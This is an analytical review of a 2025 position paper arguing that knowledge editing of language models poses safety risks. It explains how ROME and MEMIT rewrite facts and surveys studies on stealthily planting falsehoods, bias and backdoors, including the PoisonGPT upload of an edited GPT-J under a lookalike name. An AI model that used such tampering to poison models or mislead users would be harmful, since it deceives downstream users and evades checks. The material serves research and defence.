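# "Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks": the ICML 2025 position paper and the evidence for and against it

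## What knowledge editing is and what the paper claims

*Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* is about knowledge editing, a group of techniques for changing a trained language model's output about a particular fact without retraining it. Its authors are Paul Youssef, Zhixue Zhao, Daniel Braun, Jörg Schlötterer and Christin Seifert, a group centred on Marburg University in Germany with members at Sheffield and Mannheim. They posted a preprint in February 2025, and the paper appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in volume 267 of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, pages 82426–82440. They argue that editing language models poses serious safety risks that the field has largely overlooked.

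The authors give four arguments for their position. First, editing methods are easy to get, need little compute, work well and are hard to notice, which makes them attractive to malicious actors. Second, the same methods are easy to adapt to many harmful purposes. Third, people can upload and download altered models on model hubs such as Hugging Face without anyone verifying them. Fourth, the public and institutions are largely unaware that this could happen. The authors want researchers to develop countermeasures, including tamper-resistant models (models that break when someone changes their weights without permission), and to help secure the channels that models spread through.

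The paper was accepted as a position paper, which need not mean that the reviewers believed its thesis. In its 2025 call for position papers, ICML asked for arguments about what the field should do, not reports of new results. It told reviewers to judge mainly whether a position was compelling and deserved more exposure, whether or not they agreed with it. It also required a section answering serious opposing views. The 2025 programme had 73 position papers and 3,260 main-track papers, according to the fact sheet of ICML (2025). The evidence for the paper's thesis comes from experiments published elsewhere, some of them by the same authors.

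### Why people edit models, and the families of methods

A language model learns facts during training and stores them implicitly in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. There is no line of text reading "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" that someone could correct. But facts go out of date, some of what the model learned was wrong to begin with, and retraining a large model for each correction costs too much. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, were thinking of search models that need breaking news and companies that want a model to know about their own products.

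Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, so (Eiffel Tower, is in, Paris) becomes (Eiffel Tower, is in, Rome). The procedure is the same whether or not the new statement is true.

Youssef and colleagues sort editing methods into three families. The first leaves the weights unchanged and supplies the new fact from outside, either in the prompt (in-context editing) or from a memory that the system searches when a relevant question arrives. The second trains a helper network to predict, from a new fact, how the main model's weights should change. The third, locate-and-edit, finds the weights tied to a fact and computes the change directly. It includes the two best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT.

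The boundaries of knowledge editing are a bit loose. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) count a fourth type, which puts new knowledge into added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also found that a simple retrieval system outperformed every weight-editing method they tested, so an honest operator who wants an up-to-date model may have little reason to change the weights. But weight changes are the important case for the worry about model hubs, because they are distributed with the model file, unlike a doctored prompt or an outside memory.

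### How ROME rewrites one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME edits transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. Both modules add their output to the vectors. The feed-forward module consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them.

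ROME works on the second of those matrices, $W$, and treats it as a lookup store. The input vector is a key $k$, and the output vector, $Wk$, is the value $v$. If the key represents "Eiffel Tower", the value should encode properties of the tower, such as its location, that later layers can use.

To decide which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues used a procedure called causal tracing. They ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". In the first run they recorded all the internal vectors. In the second they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In the third they kept the noise but restored one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model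 with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only feed-forward outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs, so the group chose to edit feed-forward matrices in the middle layers.

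This step has not held up well as a guide to editing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and then edited them at various layers. Many of the facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that people normally edit. At ROME's default layer, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and once they accounted for the choice of layer, tracing explained only 0.1% of the variation in success. Yet ROME's average rewrite score, the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that the edit achieves, was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. The "locate" half of locate-and-edit is therefore doubtful as science, but ROME can overwrite a fact without a correct account of where the model stores it.

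With a layer chosen, the edit takes three steps.

1. Find the key $k_*$ for the subject. ROME feeds the model the subject's name after a range of short random texts, records the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the name, and averages.
2. Find a value $v_*$ that produces the new answer. An optimizer searches for a vector which, put in place of the module's output, makes the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what it was, so that the tower stays a tower. The weights have not changed yet.
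3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$.

The third step has an exact formula:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

$W'$ is the edited matrix, and $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value we want and the one the old matrix gives. The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. $C$ equals $KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys the layer already handles. Nobody has a complete list of these keys, so the ROME group estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text, up to a scale factor that cancels in the formula. $C^{-1}$ is the inverse of $C$, and the denominator is a single number that sets the size of the change.

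Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ shows that the edited matrix returns $v_*$, because the fraction becomes $v_* - Wk_*$ and the old value cancels. Many other matrices would also return $v_*$ for $k_*$, but this one changes the outputs for the existing keys least, in total squared error. It does this by using $C^{-1}$ to steer the change away from directions that existing keys use heavily. The added term is one column multiplied by one row, called a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

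### A small example

Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so $W$ maps every key to itself before the edit. Take $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 2)$.

The gap is $(0, 2) - (1, 0) = (-1, 2)$ and the denominator is 1. The column $(-1, 2)$ times the row $(1, 0)$ gives a matrix with rows $(-1, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, and adding it to the identity gives

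$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix returns $(0, 2)$ for $k_*$, as intended. It still returns $(0, 1)$ for the key $(0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to $k_*$. But the output for the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which points partly in the same direction as $k_*$, has changed from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 2)$, the value we wrote for $k_*$.

That exact match is an accident of the numbers, but the shift isn't. For any key $k$, the output moves by the gap multiplied by

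$$\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

which measures how far $k$ overlaps with $k_*$. The overlap is 1 for the edited key itself, 0 for $(0, 1)$ and 0.6 for $(0.6, 0.8)$. An edit can thus be perfectly precise for keys with no overlap and still spill onto related subjects, and how much it spills depends on how the model happens to arrange its keys. What such spillover does to real models is one of the main points of dispute over the paper.

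ROME also edits only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. The link from the Space Needle to Seattle is separate from the link from Seattle to the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits. When Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022, they warned that people could abuse direct editing to add "malicious misinformation, bias, or other adversarial data" to a model, though few people followed up on the warning.

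### How MEMIT differs

MEMIT, introduced in the 2022 paper on mass editing, writes thousands of facts into a model at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) separates two differences between MEMIT and ROME that are easy to confuse.

One is the treatment of the new facts. ROME insists that the matrix return $v_*$ exactly. MEMIT instead looks for the best compromise, by least squares, between hitting all the new values and preserving the old ones:

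$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

$\Delta$ is the change to the matrix, the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of all the new facts, $R$ contains their gaps, and $C_0$ replaces $C$, with an adjustable weight on old knowledge. In the small example, with $C_0$ again the identity, MEMIT's rule would move the output for $k_*$ only halfway, to $(0.5, 1)$, and would also halve the spillover onto $(0.6, 0.8)$. A smaller weight on old knowledge brings the output closer to the target.

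Unlike ROME, MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It makes a sixth of the required change in the first of these six layers, a fifth of the remainder in the next, and so on until the last layer, where it makes all of the change that is left. When Gupta and colleagues confined both methods to one layer and one fact at a time, both scored 92.34 out of 100 overall on GPT-J. MEMIT's advantage is in making many edits. Meng and colleagues found that after 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% of the time with ROME applied repeatedly.

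### Judging an edit, and the contrast with fine-tuning

Research on knowledge editing repeatedly uses three measures. For example, a model might be edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Efficacy is whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, so "The Eiffel Tower is in which city?" should now yield Rome. Generalization is whether it also gives the new answer when the question is reworded, as in "Where would I travel to climb the Eiffel Tower?" Specificity is whether unrelated answers stay the same, so "Where is the Louvre?" should still yield Paris.

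The ROME group built a test set, CounterFact, from 21,919 records of deliberately false statements, because a model might already have partly learned a true one. A method that scores well on it is therefore good at planting falsehoods, though the scoring is lenient. An edit counts as effective if the model rates the new answer as more probable than the old one, even if it would actually output something else. Ren and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires the new answer to be the model's top answer. They also measure portability, which tests whether the model can reason from the new fact.

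Fine-tuning is the obvious alternative. It means further training of a finished model on new data, and it normally adjusts many weights over many examples, although economical versions such as LoRA train only a small set. People generally fine-tune to give a model a skill or a style, whereas an edit aims at one fact and tries to leave everything else as it was. Early comparisons made fine-tuning look clumsy at that narrower job. These are results that Meng and colleagues reported for single CounterFact edits to GPT-J, in per cent:

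| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Plain fine-tuning taught the model the false fact but badly degraded its answers about similar subjects. Limiting the weight changes prevented that damage, but the model often failed to give the new fact when the prompt was reworded.

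More recent work has removed much of this contrast. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, noticed that editing studies had been training the model on each fact until it learned that fact, then moving to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. They returned to the standard practice of making repeated passes over the whole set. On 1,000 facts, this raised the success rate of one fine-tuning method from 75.3% to 99.7% on LLaMA-3-8B and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7B. Training on small batches of facts also reduced the damage to general abilities. Their final version, which tunes one chosen part of the model, handled 100,000 edits in sequence and worked on models of up to 72 billion parameters.

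If that is right, editing and fine-tuning differ mostly in purpose, and someone can change particular facts in a model with standard training code.

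## The authors' case that editing is a serious risk

### Cheap, effective and hard to notice

Youssef and colleagues begin with why knowledge editing would attract people who want to do harm. The groups that develop editing methods usually publish their code, and open-source libraries such as EasyEdit and FastEdit offer many of the methods through one simple interface, with worked examples. A person with modest programming skills can therefore edit a model without understanding the linear algebra behind ROME.

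An edit also needs very little data. By the authors' count, ROME, MEMIT and MEND need one example to change a fact, while LoRA and similar lightweight forms of fine-tuning need hundreds and full fine-tuning needs thousands. Editing is also fast. Changing ten facts in LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, takes almost 170 seconds with MEMIT and less than 7 seconds with MEND, not counting the time needed to train the helper network that MEND relies on.

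The comparison of data needs probably overstates editing's advantage. Hundreds of examples is a reasonable figure for teaching a model a new task, which is what LoRA is mostly for. But someone who only wants to plant one statement can train the model on that statement alone, and in the experiments described below, a simple version of this works about as well as ROME. So the authors are right that planting a fact takes few resources, but it isn't clear that it requires a special editing method.

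The authors cite ROME's scores on zsRE, a set of factual questions, as evidence that editing is effective. ROME scored 99.8% on efficacy and 88.1% on generalization, but these results come from GPT-2 XL, a small model OpenAI released in 2019 that is a poor guide to the models people download today.

The authors call an edit "stealthy" if it leaves the model's unrelated knowledge and general abilities unchanged. They argue that users would also struggle to notice an edit because ROME and MEMIT add no parameters, so the edited model runs exactly as fast as the original, and because ROME changes at most 1% of the weights. They concede that some edits have damaged models badly, but think improved versions of the methods have largely fixed this.

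### Planting falsehoods and prejudice

The authors next argue that researchers have already shown that editing can work as an attack. The fullest demonstration is *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), first released as a preprint in 2024 and published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. The group examined whether someone could plant harmful content in models trained to behave safely, and whether anyone would notice.

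They first got language models to write falsehoods by circumventing the models' safety training, then had both people and models such as GPT-4 check the results. Some were everyday claims, such as "Vaccines contain microchips". Others were specialist claims in chemistry, biology, geology, medicine and physics, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination" (osteoblasts are cells that build bone, and myelination is the growth of insulation around nerves). The group suspected that specialist claims might be harder to plant because models have less knowledge of those subjects.

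They then tried three methods on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama3-8b, two versions of Mistral, Alpaca and Vicuna. The methods were ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, and a basic form of in-context editing. After each edit they measured efficacy, generalization and portability, testing portability with a related question such as "What do immunizations contain?" An answer counted only if its meaning matched the planted falsehood, a stricter standard than CounterFact's comparison of probabilities.

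These are the results for Llama3-8b, in per cent. The top row follows from the increases that the group reported.

| | Everyday: efficacy | Everyday: generalization | Everyday: portability | Specialist: efficacy | Specialist: generalization | Specialist: portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ROME | 90 | 70 | 72 | 52 | 47 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 88 | 72 | 86 | 67 | 62 | 62 |
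| In-context editing | 76 | 65 | 66 | 60 | 61 | 33 |

ROME planted nine in ten of the everyday falsehoods, and most of them still held when the wording changed. But fine-tuning one layer did about as well on everyday falsehoods and clearly better on specialist ones. On this model, at least, an attacker would have had no reason to choose the specialised method, ROME, over fine-tuning.

Llama3-8b was also where ROME worked best on everyday falsehoods. ROME's efficacy was 85% and 73% on the two Mistral models, 75% on Vicuna and only 45% on Alpaca. Single-layer fine-tuning varied even more, reaching just 29% and 35% on the Mistral models. In-context editing scored best overall, with at least 94% efficacy on everyday falsehoods for every model except Llama3-8b, but it puts the falsehood in the prompt, so an uploaded model file would not contain it.

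Chen and colleagues conclude that specialist falsehoods tend to be harder to plant than everyday ones. This is only partly right for ROME, whose efficacy on Alpaca and Vicuna was slightly higher for specialist claims. Portability, however, was lower for specialist claims with every method on every model. With ROME, it ranged from 6% on Alpaca to 29% on Llama3-8b. In these cases the model had often learned to repeat a specialist claim, such as one about osteoblasts, but the claim had little effect on its answers to related questions.

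The group also planted prejudiced statements, such as "Poor performer in math is female". The test question described a girl and a boy who had joined a class and asked for the gender of the poor performer. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. After editing with ROME, Llama3-8b repeated 92% of the planted gender stereotypes, up from 44%, and 100% of the racial ones, up from 14.8%. The sets seem to have been small, with about 25 gender statements and 27 racial ones, judging by the steps between possible scores.

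More surprisingly, a single planted sentence changed the model's answers on other subjects. The group measured this with BBQ, a set of questions designed to expose social bias, and counted the percentage of biased answers. They averaged the results over five sentences, each planted separately. After the group used ROME to plant one gender-biased sentence in Llama3-8b, the average gender bias score rose from 63.8% to 86.4%. Race bias rose from 29.6% to 51.1%, religious bias from 68.0% to 76.0%, and bias about sexual orientation from 59.9% to 76.0%. Only disability bias stayed roughly the same. Fine-tuning one layer had effects of similar size, and raised race bias to 85.2% when the planted sentence was about race. In-context editing barely changed the scores.

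Chen and colleagues call this a catastrophic loss of fairness, but part of it may have a less dramatic explanation. Their score treats "unknown" as the unbiased answer and counts an answer that picks out a person as biased, and the planted edit replaces "unknown" with "female". A model that had only learned to stop saying "unknown" would therefore score as more biased on every subject, even if it had not become more prejudiced. That would still be a bad side effect, particularly in a system that screens job applicants.

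### How well the edits hid

To test stealth, the group compared the edited Llama3-8b with the original on four standard benchmarks, averaging over five edits of each kind. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.40 | 35.81 | 99.60 | 85.00 |
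| ROME, planting a falsehood | 61.12 | 35.24 | 99.56 | 84.96 |
| ROME, planting a bias | 61.96 | 35.88 | 99.56 | 85.36 |
| ROME, correcting an error | 59.92 | 35.88 | 99.44 | 84.80 |

The malicious edits barely changed benchmark scores. Honest corrections made with the same method lowered the BoolQ score slightly more than they did, so a small drop on such a benchmark is not enough to show that someone has tampered with a model, let alone why.

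This supports the authors' claim that edits are stealthy when they insert a single false fact, since general benchmarks contain few questions about any one subject. It supports the claim less well for edits that insert prejudice. Anyone who runs a fairness test can easily detect an edit that raises a model's gender-bias score by more than 20 points, and such an edit is also not very precise.

Youssef and colleagues list three other kinds of misuse that researchers have demonstrated. Li and colleagues used editing to install backdoors, which make a model behave as the attacker wishes whenever a secret trigger appears in the input. Hazra and colleagues found that editing one unethical answer into a model weakened its safety training on other topics. Ju and colleagues planted falsehoods in some of the models in a simulated community and found that these spread to unedited models through conversation.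 More recently, *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) introduced a benchmark for measuring how planted facts affect multi-step reasoning.

### Model hubs and PoisonGPT

A maliciously edited model does little harm until other people use it. People who upload an altered model to a hub can describe what they did to it, but Youssef and colleagues point out that neither the hub nor anyone else checks the description. They imagine someone uploading a model that supposedly summarizes news better because of extra training on a large set of articles. The model may be better, but its maker could also have edited in false claims or a political slant, and a user who tested the summaries and liked them would have no reason to look further. They think there is no way to establish that the model is solely the product of the training its maker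 describes.

The scenario is hypothetical, but a company had carried out something close to it in July 2023. Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, a post on the blog of the security company Mithril Security, described how they used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the research group that made GPT-J. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, the accuracy of the two models differed by 0.1%. (That is weak evidence of stealth, since a test of toxic language has no bearing on who landed on the moon.)

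The company had a commercial interest in the result. The post advertised AICert, a forthcoming Mithril product meant to give cryptographic proof of how a model was made, and invited readers to join the waiting list. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called the exercise a "proof-of-concept and promotional stunt". People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh, the company's chief executive, told Vice that those people probably knew about the tampering and were curious about it. The model's page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the planted falsehood.

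Hugging Face's spokeswoman replied that the site's procedures already limited the reach of such an event. She also agreed that current ways of examining models can miss critical aspects of their behaviour. Her second point seems more important to me, because no check on the site had caught the model, and Hugging Face removed it only after Mithril had publicly admitted what it was.

PoisonGPT did not test whether people would choose an edited model for its quality, as the authors imagine them doing with a news summarizer. That summarizer would need no false name. PoisonGPT depended on users mistyping or misreading EleutherAI's name, and Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload models under the real one.

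Attackers could also tamper with models that companies upload themselves. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by a US non-profit research organisation, describes how a security researcher created Hugging Face accounts in 2023 that impersonated real companies. The companies' employees mistook the accounts for official ones, joined them and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then have replaced with altered versions. The same researcher showed that EasyEdit could plant false facts in a Llama 2 model.

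### Who is aware of the danger

The last of the four arguments is that too few people expect these risks. The social half of the argument concerns ordinary users. Language models write fluent, well-organised text, and the authors cite studies in which this made people more inclined to believe it. Users who do notice a false statement will attribute it to the mistakes they know models make, so an attacker's edit can go unsuspected. This seems plausible, although the studies measured how credible people find the text, not whether they suspect tampering.

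In early 2025, Youssef and colleagues complained that Japan and Australia had no specific AI laws and that the United States had just revoked its 2023 executive order on AI safety. They thought most existing rules, including California's and China's, dealt only with training and training data, if they dealt with risks at all. They also criticised Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute for concentrating on dangers inherent in models and neglecting what other people might later do to a model.

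They made an exception for Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protections must cover manipulation of training data and manipulation of pre-trained components, which the Act calls model poisoning. A maliciously edited model inside a larger product fits that description quite well. However, the duty applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people for credit or jobs. It would cover the authors' example of a bank that uses a tampered model to decide on loans, but probably not their news summarizer. It also does not require hubs to inspect what people upload.

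The duty doesn't apply yet, either. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to postpone it. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

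Policy in the other three countries has changed somewhat since the authors wrote. Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, which mainly promotes research and use and sets no penalties. Australia's government decided in December 2025 to rely chiefly on existing laws, while setting up an AI safety institute. The United States government said in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that AI in safety-critical uses should be able to detect data poisoning, and the national standards agency, NIST (2025), published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. None of these measures requires anyone to check altered models on a hub, so the authors' complaint about legislation still largely holds.

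It holds much less well for the security profession. MITRE (2023) announced in November 2023 that it had added PoisonGPT to ATLAS, 15 months before the position paper's preprint. The entry, AML.CS0019, names ROME as the method and describes the upload under a similar name. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, had also covered the problem in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025), part of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* gives ROME as an example of direct tampering and PoisonGPT as an actual attack, and warns that the documentation published with a model can't guarantee where the model came from. Despite the 2025 in its title, that edition came out in November 2024, according to TrustThink's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2025). The next edition came out in August 2026 and still covers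 tampering with third-party models, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports.

So the people who catalogue such attacks already knew this one by name before the authors called it overlooked. A fairer complaint would be that this knowledge had not yet led to routine checks.

### Who would be harmed

The authors also consider who malicious edits could harm, and divide the people involved into four groups, including creators and fine-tuners. Creators, who build models from scratch, are hard to fool, but someone could alter a model they have released, damaging their reputation and harming everyone who relies on the model. Fine-tuners adapt existing models to a field such as law or programming. Attackers might favour these specialised models to reach people in one profession, for instance by altering a coding model so that it writes insecure software.

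Direct users run open-weight models themselves or reach them through an online service, often because they handle sensitive material. The authors give the example of a journalist, whose articles might spread a planted falsehood to millions of readers. Those readers are indirect users, who are the least able to protect themselves because they may not know that a language model was involved in what they read.

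| Group | Vulnerability | Likelihood of attack | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Low | High | High |
| Fine-tuners | Low | High | Medium |
| Direct users | Medium | High | Medium |
| Indirect users | High | High | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements. The vulnerability ratings follow fairly naturally from how much each group knows about models and where it gets them. The likelihood ratings are harder to defend, because the authors rate an attack as highly likely for all four groups but name no case of anyone maliciously editing a model outside research. MITRE classes both PoisonGPT and the impersonation of companies on Hugging Face as exercises.

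## The objections, and whether malicious edits work in practice

Youssef and colleagues answer three objections: that editing ruins models, that few people use the models an attacker could edit, and that the risk is not new. Most of the later research concerns the first objection.

### Does editing break the model?

A malicious edit won't deceive anyone if editing breaks the model. *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* cites two findings from 2024 that show editing can break a model. In one, some single edits with ROME made a model collapse, sharply raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. In the other, models edited repeatedly with ROME or MEMIT first forgot the earlier edits and eventually became unusable. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same decline with more methods. With most methods,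 a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept its general abilities intact for fewer than 20 edits. After 10,000 edits in a row, the models tested answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

Youssef and colleagues reply that researchers have already fixed these problems. This seems right for single edits. ROME's original code computed the subject's key inconsistently, and corrected versions avoid the collapse. Youssef and colleagues also say that most of the damage occurred with locate-and-edit methods and that other families of methods seemed free of it, which later results contradict.

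### Realistic tests of editing

Another objection is that edits may not work outside the laboratory. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. For the questions that Llama-2-7b-chat got wrong, they used six methods to edit in the right answers, one at a time. Such methods had succeeded about 96% of the time on the usual editing tests, but the average was 38.5% when the group scored the edited models the way question answering is normally scored.

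The gap came mainly from the usual test. Harder questions explain little of it, since scores on CounterFact also fell, from 96.5% to 55.7% on average across three models. The usual test relies on a procedure called teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct words so far in place of its own as it generates its answer. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model begins with "Juan", the test still supplies "Horacio" before the model generates the next word. The test also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer and gives partial credit for matching pieces.

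The group removed these aids step by step on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 questions. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are success rates in per cent. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while WISE and GRACE store new facts in added components.

| | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instructions added to the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
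| Model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| No partial credit | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

The last step lowers scores because edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". An honest operator would count that as a failure. An attacker would still have got the planted answer to the reader, but the repetition makes the model look broken, which is a problem for an attack that depends on nobody noticing.

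Repeated editing went much worse. After 1,000 successive edits, success averaged 9.3% across all methods and three models, mostly because of FT-M, which averaged 40.5%. (The paper's text gives 9.3% as the average without FT-M, but that average is about 3% when calculated from the paper's table.) ROME scored 0.1% on every model, and MEND, which is not a locate-and-edit method, scored zero.

These results support the sceptic less than the 38.5% average suggests, because GRACE and WISE, at 1.2% and 21.6%, pull it down. The other four methods average 52%. In realistic tests of single edits to Llama-3-8b, a corrected version of ROME succeeded on 69% of the new questions, 82% of zsRE and 88% of CounterFact. CounterFact is the closest of the three to an attack, because its edits are deliberate falsehoods. Rewording the questions lowered ROME's success to between 49% and 79%. But someone who wants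 to plant one falsehood can check whether the edit worked before uploading the model, and try again if it didn't. The study is much stronger evidence that planting hundreds of falsehoods with ROME fails than that planting one does.

Even a successful edit may be crude. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes tests with questions that reverse the meaning of the edit, so that the new answer should be wrong. It attributes most of the apparent success of editing to shortcuts, in which the model learns to produce the new answer largely regardless of what the question means. A careful user could notice this, but only by asking about the edited subject.

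### Whether edits survive further training

Many people who download a model fine-tune it before using it, which could erase an edit or leave it in place. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this across 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. Four of the position paper's five authors worked on the study. On the zsRE dataset, fine-tuning removed an average of 15.9% of editing success for GPT-J, 39.9% for Llama2 and 40.8% for GPT-2 XL. These are relative losses, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%.

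Results varied widely around the averages, depending on both the fine-tuning method and the editing method. On Llama2, full fine-tuning removed 74% of editing success, but LoRA and a similar lightweight method, DoRA, removed only 20–26%. Since the lightweight methods are the standard way to adapt a model, many edits would survive ordinary use. AlphaEdit, a descendant of MEMIT, confines its changes to directions that the model's existing knowledge barely uses. After 100 edits to Llama2, LoRA lowered AlphaEdit's success by 35 percentage points and MEMIT's by 10. The group suspects that fine-tuning can freely overwrite those little-used directions. If so, confining an edit to them disrupts the model less but also makes the edit easier to remove.

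Cheng and colleagues also report that tuning only the edited layers removes more edits than tuning every layer. With 100 AlphaEdit edits on Llama2, edit success was 96% before fine-tuning, 98% after tuning all layers and 66% after tuning only the edited ones. With 1,000 edits, the figures were 100%, 91% and 58%. This advantage may not be real, because the paper's main results list the same all-layer figures, 98% and 90.55%, for GPT-2 XL. For Llama2, the main results give 48–66% after ordinary fine-tuning, and compared with those figures, tuning only the edited layers removed no more edits. It also reduced performance on the task the fine-tuning was meant to teach, from about 81% to 65%.

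All of these experiments used at least 100 edits, but an attacker may make only one. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) tested single edits by planting 50 false facts in GPT-2 XL one at a time, then fine-tuning the models on data with any text about those facts removed. ROME's edits faded faster than facts learned in the model's original training, except when the fine-tuning data consisted of short factual statements like the edits themselves. Results on Llama3-8B were similar.

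In their worked example, ROME made the model name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 with a probability of 99.2%. That probability fell to 29.7% after less than half a pass through the fine-tuning data, and to 4.9% after 1.2 passes. But the model's top answer became Intel rather than the correct answer, Microsoft. Fine-tuning can therefore remove an attacker's false answer but leave the user with a different false answer.

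The study also casts some doubt on how stealthy edits are. Before any fine-tuning, editing lowered the share of ordinary facts the model got right from 100% to about 80%.

### Edits and multi-step reasoning

If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also change its answer about which country the tower is in. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark mentioned earlier, tests whether planted facts carry through to a model's reasoning in this way. It combines existing datasets into nearly 6,900 test items. Most concern misinformation, including 4,868 that require two or more steps of reasoning, while 800 concern unsafe behaviour and 127 bias.

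They edited three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. These are the results for ROME on misinformation, in per cent:

| | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the planted answer | 99.1 | 87.2 | 99.4 |
| Applies it to related questions | 58.4 | 53.9 | 56.0 |
| Leaves unrelated answers unchanged | 41.7 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Multi-step answers consistent with the edit | 21.0 | 24.3 | 18.3 |

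The multi-step scores were 15.6%, 21.5% and 16.7% before editing, so ROME had almost no effect on them. A falsehood planted with ROME therefore mostly affects answers to direct questions about its subject. In-context editing scored higher, at 30–46%, but it doesn't change the model file.

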